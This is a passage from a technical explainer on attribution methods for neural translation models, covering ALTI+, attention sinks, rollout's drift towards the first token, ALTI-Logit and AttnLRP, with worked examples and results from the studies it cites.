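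The speech models help explain the dip. With a pretrained encoder, the source contribution rose quickly from the start. In the model trained from scratch, it dipped first, took about 30,000 updates to level off, and never reached the level of the model with the pretrained encoder. Alastruey and colleagues conclude that the decoder ignores the encoder only until the encoder produces something useful, and doesn't need an initial phase of learning the target language alone. Their setup supports this reading, because the decoder trained with the pretrained encoder started from random weights and still had to learn the target language.

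### Alignment error rate

Human alignments cover only source words, so Ferrando and colleagues tested only the source side of ALTI+, using alignment error rate (AER) on the 508 German–English sentence pairs. They took the contributions from the fifth decoder layer of a six-layer model, where alignment tends to be best, and averaged over five models trained from different random starting weights. The table also includes two results from an earlier study by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, which used the same test set and baseline.

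| Method | AER (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 ± 1.7 |
| Vector norms, with residual and layer normalisation | 42.5 ± 0.8 |
| Vector norms, attention only | 41.4 ± 1.4 |
| Attention weights, closing tokens ignored | 39.3 ± 1.5 |
| ALTI+ contributions | 38.8 ± 1.3 |
| Attention weights, closing tokens ignored and heads weighted | 38.5 ± 1.7 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 |

ALTI+ improves on raw attention by 8.9 points and on the best vector norms by 2.6. But ignoring the attention on the source's final full stop and end-of-sentence token does about as well. Much of ALTI+'s advantage over raw attention probably comes from giving the end-of-sentence token a contribution close to zero.

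The test also covers only the contributions in $\mathbf{S}^{(5)}$, before ALTI+ multiplies by the encoder matrix or combines the decoder layers. Complete ALTI+ scores are likely to be more spread out. A source token supplies only 41% of the German–English encoder's output vector at its own position (a little over 47% in the smallest M2M model), so even if the decoder used only the encoder output at the position of "bellt", other source tokens would receive more than half of the credit. Such scores may fairly describe what the model used, but they would make a poor word alignment.

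### Skipping the source with the end-of-sentence token

The largest cause of alignment errors in the 2021 study was attention from target words to the source sentence's final full stop or end-of-sentence token, which accounted for 60.6% of all errors in the best layer.

The weights of an attention head must sum to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when the source isn't needed. But it can put most of that weight on a token whose value vector, $\mathbf{W}_V^h\boldsymbol{e}_j$, is close to zero. Suppose ordinary words have value vectors of length 2 and the end-of-sentence token has one of length 0.05. With a weight of 0.1 on that token, the head's output can be as long as 1.8. With a weight of 0.9, it can't be longer than about 0.25. The residual is the same size in both cases, so the prefix makes up much more of the result in the second.

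Ferrando and Costa-jussà found such value vectors. In their example sentence, the vector of the end-of-sentence token had almost zero length in every head. In each of five separately trained models, the head with the best alignments also had a near-zero vector for one token at the end of the sentence. This was the final full stop in one model and the end-of-sentence token in the others, so the choice of token seems to depend partly on chance. Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that BERT uses its separator token in a similar way, and large language models have comparable tokens, called attention sinks.

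The words that attend to closing tokens partly fit this explanation. For 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, the closing tokens received more than half of the attention, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals. The earlier examples "by" and "for" are prepositions that the prefix made easy to guess. Ferrando and Costa-jussà generalise this to function words, which is too broad, since the figure was only 9.4% for determiners and 4.5% for auxiliary verbs. The figure for nouns was higher, at 24%. Some of these nouns may be the last pieces of long words, such as rare names, which the prefix helps to predict once the model has written the beginning.

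ALTI+ can measure the effect directly because it gives the residual in cross-attention its own contribution. Ferrando and colleagues compared this contribution with the attention weight on the end-of-sentence token across 1,000 German–English sentences. They found that the two were highly correlated in almost every layer, most strongly in the last ones, and concluded that the model uses the token to skip the source and let information from the prefix through.

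The correlation is good evidence that the mechanism operates across many sentences, but the two quantities are not fully independent. If a token's value vector is almost zero, more attention to it must shrink the cross-attention output, so the residual's share rises more or less automatically. The correlation also doesn't establish whether skipping the source helps the model translate. One could test that by preventing the decoder from attending to the token and seeing which predictions change.

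The residual in upper layers also carries source information, so a model could read the source in early layers and skip it in later ones. The complete ALTI+ score accounts for this, but a single layer's contribution doesn't.

### Source contribution by language

M2M allows languages to be compared within one model, so differences in model depth do not affect the comparison. Ferrando and colleagues used the 418-million-parameter version and a set of sentences translated into many languages. They chose English, Spanish and French, which each have over 100 million sentence pairs available for training, and Zulu and Xhosa, which have fewer than 1 million.

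The source contribution was lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa. An obvious explanation is that the model has seen too little of these languages to connect them reliably with English, so it relies mostly on the words it has already generated. In the same study, the source contribution dropped similarly when an unknown-word token inserted into the prefix made the bilingual model hallucinate.

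Word structure may also affect the average source contribution. Zulu and Xhosa build long words out of many parts, and tokenizers often split these words into several tokens. If the later tokens of a word depend more on the target prefix, as they seem to in English, the average will be lower even in a good translation. Comparing only the first token of each word would reduce this problem.

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* supports the first explanation to some extent. It tested translation in both directions between English and 32 other languages, and found that M2M models relied less on the source when translating to or from languages with little training data. Word pieces in the output can't easily explain the effect when translating from these languages, since the output is English. SMaLL100's source contributions were similar regardless of how much training data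 a language had, so a low source contribution isn't inevitable for languages with little data.

### How high a source contribution should be

Typical source contribution varies widely between models. Alastruey and colleagues found about 65% in their text translation model. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) found an average of only 39.0% when the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB translated short English sentences about people into 164 languages. They set the threshold for low contribution at 40%, slightly above this average, because offensive words that weren't in the source were particularly common below that level. However, 45.2% of harmless words that translated a description of a person also fell below the threshold.

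Facebook Research's *ALTI+*, a software tool for computing the scores, includes a German–English example. The source sentence says that the breakfast buffet is very good and varied, but the model wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The average source contribution was 0.40 for this output and 0.47 for a correct translation that the model was made to follow word by word. Facebook Research says to expect about 0.5 or more, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have rejected both translations, even though the correct one scored higher.

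### Feed-forward blocks and competing words

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI+, like ALTI, leaves out the feed-forward blocks. In a translation model, this omission distorts the measured source contribution if the blocks tend to strengthen information from either the source sentence or the target prefix more than the other.

They also acknowledge that ALTI+ can't explain why the model preferred one word to another. Like ALTI, the method stops at the last layer's vector. In the breakfast example, "staff" and "breakfast" both follow the prefix "The", with the same source sentence, so the vector is the same and ALTI+ gives the wrong word exactly the same scores as the right one. The difference between 0.40 and 0.47 comes entirely from later positions, where the two prefixes differ.

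Some of the same researchers later developed ALTI-Logit, which starts from the logit of a chosen word and so can distinguish "staff" from "breakfast". But it still doesn't trace the contributions of feed-forward blocks back to earlier layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

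## What changes when source and translation share one sequence

ALTI+ relies on the source and the target prefix entering the decoder through separate components, which a decoder-only model doesn't have. Its arithmetic needs almost no change for such a model, but the source contribution then also depends on the length and order of the prompt.

### How close the two designs are

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?*, treat a decoder-only model as an encoder-decoder model with extra constraints, which they call a regularised encoder-decoder. It differs from the ordinary design in five ways:

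- The encoder and decoder share their parameters.
- Each decoder layer reads the source vectors from the matching encoder layer instead of the encoder's final output.
- One attention step covers the source and the prefix together.
- Position numbers run on from the source into the translation.
- The model also learns to predict the source tokens.

The algebra of rollout shows the same kinship. Suppose the sequence consists of a source sentence and its translation, with nothing else. Each layer's ALTI matrix then has four blocks:

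$$\mathbf{C}^{(l)} = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{C}_{SS}^{(l)} & 0 \\ \mathbf{C}_{TS}^{(l)} & \mathbf{C}_{TT}^{(l)} \end{pmatrix}$$

$\mathbf{C}_{TS}$ holds what translation positions take from source positions, and the other blocks follow the same pattern. The zero comes from the mask. Multiplying the layers gives the source scores

$$\mathbf{R}_{TS}^{(l)} = \mathbf{C}_{TT}^{(l)}\,\mathbf{R}_{TS}^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{C}_{TS}^{(l)}\,\mathbf{R}_{SS}^{(l-1)} .$$

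This formula is the same as ALTI+'s, except that $\mathbf{R}_{SS}^{(l-1)}$ replaces the encoder matrix $\mathbf{E}$. $\mathbf{E}$ was the same for every decoder layer, whereas $\mathbf{R}_{SS}^{(l-1)}$ measures how much the source tokens have mixed by layer $l-1$. When the sequence contains only the source and its translation, the source contribution therefore means the same as in ALTI+.

Most prompts contain more than the source and its translation, and source positions take in information from any text before them. If 30% of the information at the source positions came from an instruction and examples, a translation token that drew only on those positions would have a source contribution of 0.70. In an encoder-decoder model it would be 1, because the encoder receives only the source.

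### One softmax for the whole prompt

Cross-attention weights always sum to one over the source. In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) adapted a method for simultaneous translation to Gemma 4, a decoder-only model. The method uses attention to find which source word the model is translating, and stops when the speaker hasn't finished that word yet. In Gemma 4, the weights on the source span don't sum to one, and most of the attention in the heads they chose fell outside that span.

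Fu and colleagues describe a related effect, which they call attention degeneration. If all positions are equally likely to receive attention, each of $N$ source tokens has an expected weight of $1/N$ in cross-attention, but $1/(N+i)$ when the same softmax also covers $i$ target tokens. With 20 source tokens, the expected weight of each stays at 5% in cross-attention. In the shared softmax, it falls from 4.8% at the first target token to 2.5% at the twentieth, and the total weight on the source falls from 95% to 50%.

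From this they derive limits on how much the attention output $z_i$ can change when a source vector $x_j$ changes:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}\right\| \le C\left(\frac{1}{N} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad C\left(\frac{1}{N+i} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right),$$

where the first limit is for cross-attention, the second is for joint attention, and each holds with probability at least $1-\delta^2$. The result is weaker than it looks. At $\delta = 0.5$, where the limits hold with a probability of 75%, the square root is 0.83 in both, so the difference between 0.05 and 0.025 hardly matters. A lower limit also doesn't prove a lower sensitivity. Their experiment is better evidence. When Fu and colleagues added small random changes to source vectors, the effect on the decoder-only model's attention output shrank as the translation grew.

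A long prompt lowers the source's equal share from the start, so the growing target prefix dilutes it little further. With 300 tokens of instructions and examples before the source, the share is 6.2% at the first target token and 5.9% at the twentieth.

Fu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch for 13 translation directions. The decoder-only model averaged 30.45 BLEU, compared with 31.86 for the encoder-decoder model. Adding a second attention step that attends only to the source, much like cross-attention, raised the decoder-only score to 31.57. Some of that gain may come from size, because the extra step increased the model from 29.3 to 35.6 million parameters. The encoder-decoder model had 47.1 million.

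### Renormalising the source's share

In an encoder-decoder model, whatever doesn't come from the source comes from the prefix. In a prompt with other material, one can restore this two-way split by leaving the rest out. If the source tokens have a total score of $S$ and the prefix tokens a total of $P$, the renormalised share is

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+P} .$$

The table applies this to three invented cases.

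| Case | Instruction and examples | Source | Prefix | Source against prefix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Five examples | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Five examples, one of which the model copies | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The source's share of the total more than halves from the first case to the second, although the balance between source and prefix doesn't change. The renormalised share is therefore the fairer figure to compare with one from an encoder-decoder model. But that share is also the same in the third case, where the model is copying an example and the translation is wrong. The copying shows up only in the share of the total, though a low share can also mean that the model is making good use of other context, as Zaranis and colleagues point out.

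Another option is to renormalise over the source span, dividing each source token's score by $S$. For a single attention head, this has an exact meaning. If $a_j$ is the attention score of position $j$ before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_{k \in \text{source}} \alpha_k} = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_{k \in \text{source}} e^{a_k}},$$

which is the weight the head would have given if its softmax had covered only the source. This recovers something like a row of cross-attention weights. For scores that run through many layers, the result isn't what the model would have done without the examples, because the examples also shaped the vectors at later positions.

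Renormalising over the span also discards the span's total score. "Bellt" gets 0.6 whether its original score was 0.30 out of 0.50 or 0.006 out of 0.01, and in the second case the ranking of source words may be little more than noise.

### What a source position can contain

Under a causal mask, only the last source position can summarise the whole sentence. In "Der Hund bellt.", that position is the full stop. A high attention weight on the full stop may therefore mean that the model is using information from the whole sentence, or that it is using almost no information. Rollout helps to distinguish these cases by tracing the full stop's vector back to the words that went into it.

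The summary of the source may also sit in tokens outside it. In Fuxa and Macháček's prompt, the translation instruction comes after the source sentence. The instruction tokens can attend to the source, and the translation can then get source information from them without attending to the source positions. Scores from a single layer miss this route, but rollout includes it. If the instruction comes first instead, the source vectors can already depend on the target language.

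The mask also gives early source tokens more routes to the translation. In "Der Hund bellt.", information from "Der" can pass through any of the four token positions, while information from the full stop can pass only through its own.

To measure how much the mask lowers translation quality, Fu and colleagues let a decoder-only model attend in both directions over the source. This raised the average BLEU score from 30.45 to 31.43 without adding parameters, closing about 70% of the gap to the encoder-decoder model. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the second attention step, and its result agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in larger models.

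### Why rollout drifts towards the first token

Suppose three tokens spread their attention evenly over themselves and everything before them, and there are no residual connections. The attention matrix is

$$\mathbf{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix} .$$

After one layer, the last token draws equally on all three. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but the second position is now half first token, and the third position is a third first token. The first token's share is therefore

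$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.61 ,$$

and the other two get 0.28 and 0.11. After three layers, the shares are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row never changes. The other positions pass some of their score to it in every layer and get none back. Without the mask, all three rows would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and multiplying the matrix by itself would change nothing.

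Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this happens in general. They study a model made only of attention layers, with one head each and no residual connections, and assume that its learned matrices stay within fixed bounds. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every permitted weight is then larger than some $\varepsilon > 0$. It follows that the share of input token $j$ at any position shrinks at least geometrically with depth $t$:

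$$P_{ij}^{(t)} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t \quad \text{for } j > 1 .$$

The entire score ends up on the first token. If the first $K$ tokens can attend to each other in both directions, the score instead converges on all $K$, and each keeps some of it. A source sentence at the start of the sequence could be these $K$ tokens, and extra depth would then push the score towards the source as a whole, as in ALTI+.

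Positional encodings work against the drift. Some models lower the attention score by a fixed amount $m$ for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that in these models the most influential token at depth $t$ is about $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With $m = 0.8$, the value in their experiments, that distance is 1.6 tokens at $t = 2$ and 9.8 at $t = 12$. More depth still shifts influence towards earlier tokens, but it does so gradually.

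If the three tokens in the example are an instruction, a source word and a prefix word, the drift lowers the source word's share of the total from 0.33 to 0.28 and then to 0.18. Renormalised against the prefix word alone, its share rises from 0.50 to 0.71 and then to 0.83. The two measures move in opposite directions even though every layer does the same thing.

### How residual connections slow it

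If attention supplies a share $\lambda$ of each new vector and the residual connection supplies the rest, the last token's own share after $L$ layers is $(1-\tfrac{2}{3}\lambda)^L$. The second token's share is $2\big[(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda)^L - (1-\tfrac{2}{3}\lambda)^L\big]$, and the first token's share is the remainder. The table lists the shares of the first, second and third tokens in that order.

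| Layers | No residual ($\lambda = 1$) | Half residual ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Mostly residual ($\lambda = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.81 |
| 12 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.36, 0.21, 0.44 |
| 32 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.72, 0.17, 0.11 |

The fixed half in attention rollout delays the collapse by only a few layers, and current models have dozens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that the collapse depends on the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers. Later tokens keep some of their score if this sum stays finite as layers are added. If it grows without limit, as it does for any constant $\lambda$ above zero, the first token eventually has the whole score.

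They therefore measured $\lambda$ in each layer, from the sizes of the vectors before attention, after attention, and in the update itself:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X^{(t)}\| + \|\mathrm{Attn}(X^{(t-1)})\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|} .$$

For example, if an update of length 2 turns a vector of length 10 into one of length 11, $\lambda$ is 3/22, or about 0.14. Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared three versions of rollout with gradient-based estimates of how strongly each input position affected the prediction. They measured the mismatch as the average distance the scores would have to move, as a fraction of the sequence length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mismatch was 0.62 without a residual, 0.60 with $\lambda$ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the measured values of $\lambda$.

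This is encouraging for ALTI, which also takes the weight of the residual from the model's actual vectors. But the test compares averages over many texts, so it doesn't validate the score of any single source word. It also assumes gradient attributions are correct, although a check with blanked-out tokens supports that assumption.

Herasimchyk and colleagues often found a U-shaped pattern of influence, with more at both ends of the sequence than in the middle, so some of the weight on early tokens reflects real influence. Position is not the only factor, however. When Zaranis and colleagues applied ALTI to translation prompts, earlier examples tended to score higher than later ones, but a task description at the very start scored far below the examples that followed it.

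### Attention sinks

The drift occurs even without a preference for the first token, since all the weights in the example were equal. Real models do have such a preference. In decoder-only models, the first token is usually an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but passes on little information.

Xiao and colleagues named the effect in 2023 while trying to process long texts more efficiently. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), they kept only the most recent tokens in memory, and the model's predictions became far worse as soon as the first few tokens were dropped. Keeping four of those early tokens solved the problem, although the tokens carried almost no meaning.

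*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a sink forms. In the smallest GPT-2, tested on 300 short texts, tokens in the second half of a text gave 56% of their attention to the first position in layers 4 to 11 of 12. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector. The first feed-forward block turns the vector for position one into a few extremely large values, and the attention heads respond to exactly those values through a constant term in their queries.

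Replacing the first position's vector with the second's cut the sink from 56% to 2%. Erasing the first word but keeping its position vector changed nothing, so the position creates the sink rather than the word. Removing the constant term from the queries reduced the sink to 25%. But many other models lack this term and still have sinks, and the same is true of every other part of this circuit. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore conclude that no single mechanism explains sinks.

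Accounts of newer models agree on part of this pattern. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the sink in Llama 2 appears abruptly around the second layer, just as the first token's vector becomes much longer. This timing suggests a link, but an intervention would provide stronger evidence. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces such extreme values to a single layer and links them to its normalisation and weights. But according to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), similar-looking sinks may come from different computations.

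Researchers also disagree about what a sink is for. Some think a head attends to it when no other token is relevant, in which case its attribution score should be close to zero. Others think the model stores information there for later use, in which case its score should go to the tokens that information came from.

The mask prevents the first token in the sequence from attending to anything after it, so its vector can't store any information about the source. Only a later sink could do that. Fu and colleagues observed strong attention on the first token of the translation. This token comes after the whole source and could hold a summary of it, but they suggest that the model uses the token to tell source and translation apart.

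Attention rollout is badly distorted when the first token of the prompt acts as an attention sink. If every later position gave that token 56% of its attention in eight successive layers, rollout with a residual weight of one half would assign it at least 93% of the score. ALTI gives the token a low score if its value vectors are short, but does not account for how the sink lowers the other attention weights.

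The location of the attention sink also affects how well raw attention measures source use. When an encoder-decoder model ignores the source by attending to the final source tokens, raw attention overstates source use. In a decoder-only model, the sink is usually outside the source, so the same behaviour lowers the source's share of attention.

In encoder-decoder models, attention sinks can also depend on token type. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that NLLB's attention concentrates on language tags and punctuation regardless of their position, and recommends dropping these tokens before analysing attention. Dropping the first token of a prompt is just as easy, but it doesn't remove sinks elsewhere.

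Some newer models have less need for a sink because a gate on the attention output lets a head output nothing. ALTI could include this gate in each token's vector and treat it as fixed, as it does the attention weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also describes designs that replace the residual's running sum with a learned weighting over the outputs of many earlier blocks. These are harder to accommodate because rollout multiplies one layer by the next, so it would need extra terms for connections that skip several layers.

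### Normalisation, gated feed-forward blocks and memory

Ferrando and colleagues derived ALTI for normalisation after the residual, but most current decoder-only models normalise first:

$$\widetilde{\boldsymbol{x}}_i = \boldsymbol{x}_i + \sum_j\sum_h \mathbf{W}_O^h\,\alpha_{i,j}^h\,\mathbf{W}_V^h\,N(\boldsymbol{x}_j) .$$

Here $N$ normalises each token's vector separately. This makes the decomposition easier, because the terms already add up to the output and no longer share a standard deviation that depends on all of them. It also limits the effect of a sink's extreme length, since $N$ rescales the vector to a standard size before the head computes its value.

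However, the residual can now grow from layer to layer because nothing shrinks it. If a token's own vector is (8, 2) and another token adds (0, 2), ALTI gives the other token a contribution of 0.17. If the token's own vector has grown to (80, 20) in a higher layer, the same addition contributes only 0.02. Such growth would slow the drift towards the first token, but it would also reduce the contributions ALTI assigns to source tokens in the upper layers.

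Many decoder-only models, including Llama 2, also use gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two transformed copies of the same vector:

$$\mathrm{FF}(\boldsymbol{x}) = \mathbf{W}_2\big(\varphi(\mathbf{W}_g\boldsymbol{x}) \odot \mathbf{W}_1\boldsymbol{x}\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is a simple non-linear function. ALTI skips feed-forward blocks anyway, but a method that wants to include them has to divide a product. Leave $\varphi$ aside and suppose the source supplies 2 of the first factor and 3 of the second, while the prefix supplies 1 of each. The product is $3 \times 4 = 12$. Of this, 6 comes from the source alone and 1 from the prefix alone, but the remaining 5 comes from terms that multiply one by the other. Treating the first factor as fixed gives the source 75% of the total, whereas splitting the mixed terms equally gives it 71%. Neither answer is more correct than the other.

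Finally, the method needs much more memory and computation. ALTI computes a vector for every pair of positions in every layer. For a 20-token sentence, an encoder with 512-dimensional vectors needs about 200,000 numbers per layer. For a 500-token prompt, Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096-dimensional vectors, needs about 513 million, or roughly a gigabyte per layer. Zaranis and colleagues had to drop long prompts and couldn't use models larger than 7 billion parameters. Processing one position at a time and keeping only the scores can save memory, but not computation.

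Even the attention weights are harder to get, because fast software computes attention in a single fused step and never stores the full matrix. Fuxa and Macháček recorded the queries and keys of eight heads per language pair and recomputed only the weights between the new words and the source. This takes little compute, and it was enough because they needed only those weights. It wouldn't be enough for rollout, which traces every position through every layer.

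## What a score explains: a hidden vector, a word or a whole output

ALTI and ALTI+ explain the last hidden vector, so their scores are the same whichever competing output word is being explained, such as "staff" or "breakfast". Someone debugging a translation usually wants to know why the model wrote a particular word or which parts of the prompt led to the whole sentence, and each question needs its own calculation.

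### From the hidden vector to a word's logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, introduced ALTI-Logit, which divides the logit of a chosen word among the input tokens. In a model that normalises before each block, the last vector at position $t$ is the vector the token started with plus everything the blocks have added:

$$\boldsymbol{x}_t^{L} = \boldsymbol{x}_t^{0} + \sum_{l}\boldsymbol{a}_t^{l} + \sum_{l}\boldsymbol{f}_t^{l} .$$

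Here $\boldsymbol{a}_t^l$ is the output of the attention block in layer $l$ and $\boldsymbol{f}_t^l$ that of the feed-forward block. The logit of word $w$ is the dot product of this vector with the word's learned vector $\boldsymbol{u}_w$. (Most models normalise once more before this step, which one can treat as a fixed rescaling.) Attention is itself a sum of one vector $T_{t,j}^l(\boldsymbol{x}_j^{l-1})$ per position $j$, if the attention weights and the standard deviations in the normalisation count as constants. The logit is therefore also a sum:

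$$\ell_w = \boldsymbol{x}_t^{0}\cdot\boldsymbol{u}_w + \sum_{l}\boldsymbol{f}_t^{l}\cdot\boldsymbol{u}_w + \sum_{l}\sum_{j} T_{t,j}^{l}(\boldsymbol{x}_j^{l-1})\cdot\boldsymbol{u}_w .$$

Each term is a number of logits, and a negative term counts against the word.

The terms in the double sum belong to positions inside the model, whose vectors already mix several tokens. ALTI-Logit uses ALTI to undo the mixing. If $M_{j,s}^{l-1}$ is the share of input token $s$ in the vector at position $j$ when it enters layer $l$, then token $s$ contributes

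$$\Delta_{w\leftarrow s} = \sum_{l}\sum_{j} M_{j,s}^{l-1}\; T_{t,j}^{l}(\boldsymbol{x}_j^{l-1})\cdot\boldsymbol{u}_w .$$

In an example by Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of the next word, "time". The token "upon" supplies half of the vector at the first position and a quarter at the second, so it contributes $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$ to that logit.

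ALTI-Logit doesn't assign the feed-forward terms to any token, which can hide the word that influenced the prediction. After "William described this", one component of a feed-forward block raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies" because the sentence contains "this", but ALTI-Logit attributes the increase to the block rather than to "this".

### Why this word and not another

A single logit says little on its own, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, since

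$$\ell_w - \ell_f = \log\frac{P(w)}{P(f)} .$$

A difference of 2 means that the model considers $w$ about 7.4 times as likely as $f$. A contrastive attribution divides this difference among the tokens, and with ALTI-Logit one only has to subtract one set of scores from the other:

$$\Delta_{(w-f)\leftarrow s} = \Delta_{w\leftarrow s} - \Delta_{f\leftarrow s} .$$

Suppose a decoder-only model is about to write "barks", and attention has brought the vector (4, 1) from "dog" and (1, 2) from "bellt". The word vectors are (1, 1) for "barks", (1, −1) for "sleeps" and (−1, 1) for "bark". (To keep the example small, there is one layer and no mixing.)

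| Token | Logit of "barks" | "barks" rather than "sleeps" | "barks" rather than "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| "bellt" | 3 | 4 | 2 |

"Dog" contributes most to the logit of "barks", but it also supports "sleeps", because both verbs are singular. The choice between "barks" and "sleeps" depends more on "bellt". The choice between "barks" and "bark" depends mostly on "dog", which is singular. For a mistranslation, the obvious contrast is between the wrong word and the correct one.

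Ferrando and colleagues applied this to grammar, where a known word determines the correct form. In "A report about the Impressionists has", GPT-2 should prefer "has" to "have" because of "report", and the method credited that word. Across their test sentences, the deciding words tended to contribute less when the model preferred the ungrammatical form. This pattern is useful for diagnosis, but it isn't independent evidence for the method. When the model prefers the wrong form, the logit difference is negative, so low contributions are largely expected.

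The same calculation works for cross-attention in an encoder-decoder model, where each encoder position adds to the logit of the next word. On the German–English test set, linking each word to the source position that added most gave an alignment error rate (AER) of 26.0%, compared with 38.8% for the contributions that ALTI+ uses. For M2M, the rate fell from 36.4% to 27.3%. These figures are for each model's best layer and measure agreement with human alignments rather than faithfulness. The improvement makes sense because scores based on a logit, unlike attention weights, can differ between "barks" and "sleeps".

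The source contribution can no longer be read as a percentage. If the source tokens add 6 logits and the prefix subtracts 2, the source has 150% of the total. Taking absolute values gives 75%, but this counts evidence against the word as evidence for it.

### AttnLRP

ALTI-Logit doesn't trace feed-forward blocks and takes the attention weights as given. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) removes both restrictions by adapting layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to large language models. It also starts from a logit or the difference between two logits, but propagates it back through every block down to single neurons.

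An earlier study, *XAI for Transformers* (2022), found that attention heads and layer normalisation need special rules to keep relevance constant. It treated both the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. AttnLRP also treats the standard deviation as a constant, but it adds two rules that let relevance flow into the attention weights and from there to the queries and keys.

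One rule for products, such as an attention weight times a value, gives each factor half of the product's relevance, regardless of the factor's size. The rule also determines how to divide a gated feed-forward block. In the earlier example, the source supplied 2 of 3 in one factor and 3 of 4 in the other, so its share is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34 \approx 0.71$, the same as when the mixed terms are split equally.

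The other rule, for the softmax, multiplies the gradient by the input. If $a_i$ is an attention score and $\alpha_i$ the resulting weight, this works out as

$$R(a_i) = a_i\Big(R(\alpha_i) - \alpha_i\sum_k R(\alpha_k)\Big) .$$

If attention scores of 1 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and all the relevance is on the larger weight, the score of 1 gets 27% of the relevance and the score of 0 gets none. The other 73% is lost. In the LRP of Voita and colleagues, the two scores shared the full amount, 64% to 36%. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* defends the loss by arguing that a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output resembles a constant. The argument is fair, but relevance still isn't conserved at this step. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at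 Inference Time* (2026) adopts these rules but nevertheless describes the total as preserved across layers.

The softmax rule can capture an effect that ALTI misses. If only the weight on "bellt" has relevance, an attention sink with a positive attention score gets negative relevance, because it took weight away from "bellt". The size of this negative relevance is less trustworthy, since adding a constant to all the attention scores changes their relevance without changing the weights.

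The product rule has a similar weakness. Suppose a model multiplies $a$, $b$ and $c$. If it computes $ab$ first, the rule gives $a$ and $b$ a quarter each and $c$ a half. If it computes $bc$ first, $a$ gets the half, even though the product is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises this objection, which is serious if the aim is to explain what a model computes rather than how someone wrote the code.

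AttnLRP needs one ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, about as much compute as a gradient. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on two decoder-only models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, and on Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, so the method isn't tied to either design. Its rule for ordinary linear layers divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions, much as Ding, Liu and colleagues did in 2017. AttnLRP scores can therefore be negative, so their sum over the source isn't a proper share, which is also true of ALTI-Logit. Whether AttnLRP or ALTI-Logit is more accurate seems to depend on the model family.

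### Information flow routes

A score per token doesn't show which parts of the model carried the information. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita describe the model as a graph. Its nodes are the vectors at each position and layer, and its edges are the attention heads, feed-forward blocks and residual connections. The full graph is too large to read. For a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and an input of 100 tokens, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) counts 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges.

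Ferrando and Voita's algorithm keeps only a small part of the model's computation graph. It starts at the last hidden vector and uses ALTI's closeness formula to score every edge leading into that vector. It keeps the edges that score above a threshold, then repeats the step from the nodes where those edges start, until it reaches the input. In one example, with a threshold of 0.04, the remaining edges show how GPT-2 arrives at the name "Mary".

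The threshold applies to each edge separately. It keeps three successive edges of 0.05, although the path they form carries about 0.01% of the final vector, and removes twenty parallel edges of 0.03 that together carry 60%. A source word missing from the graph may therefore still have influenced the prediction through many weak connections.

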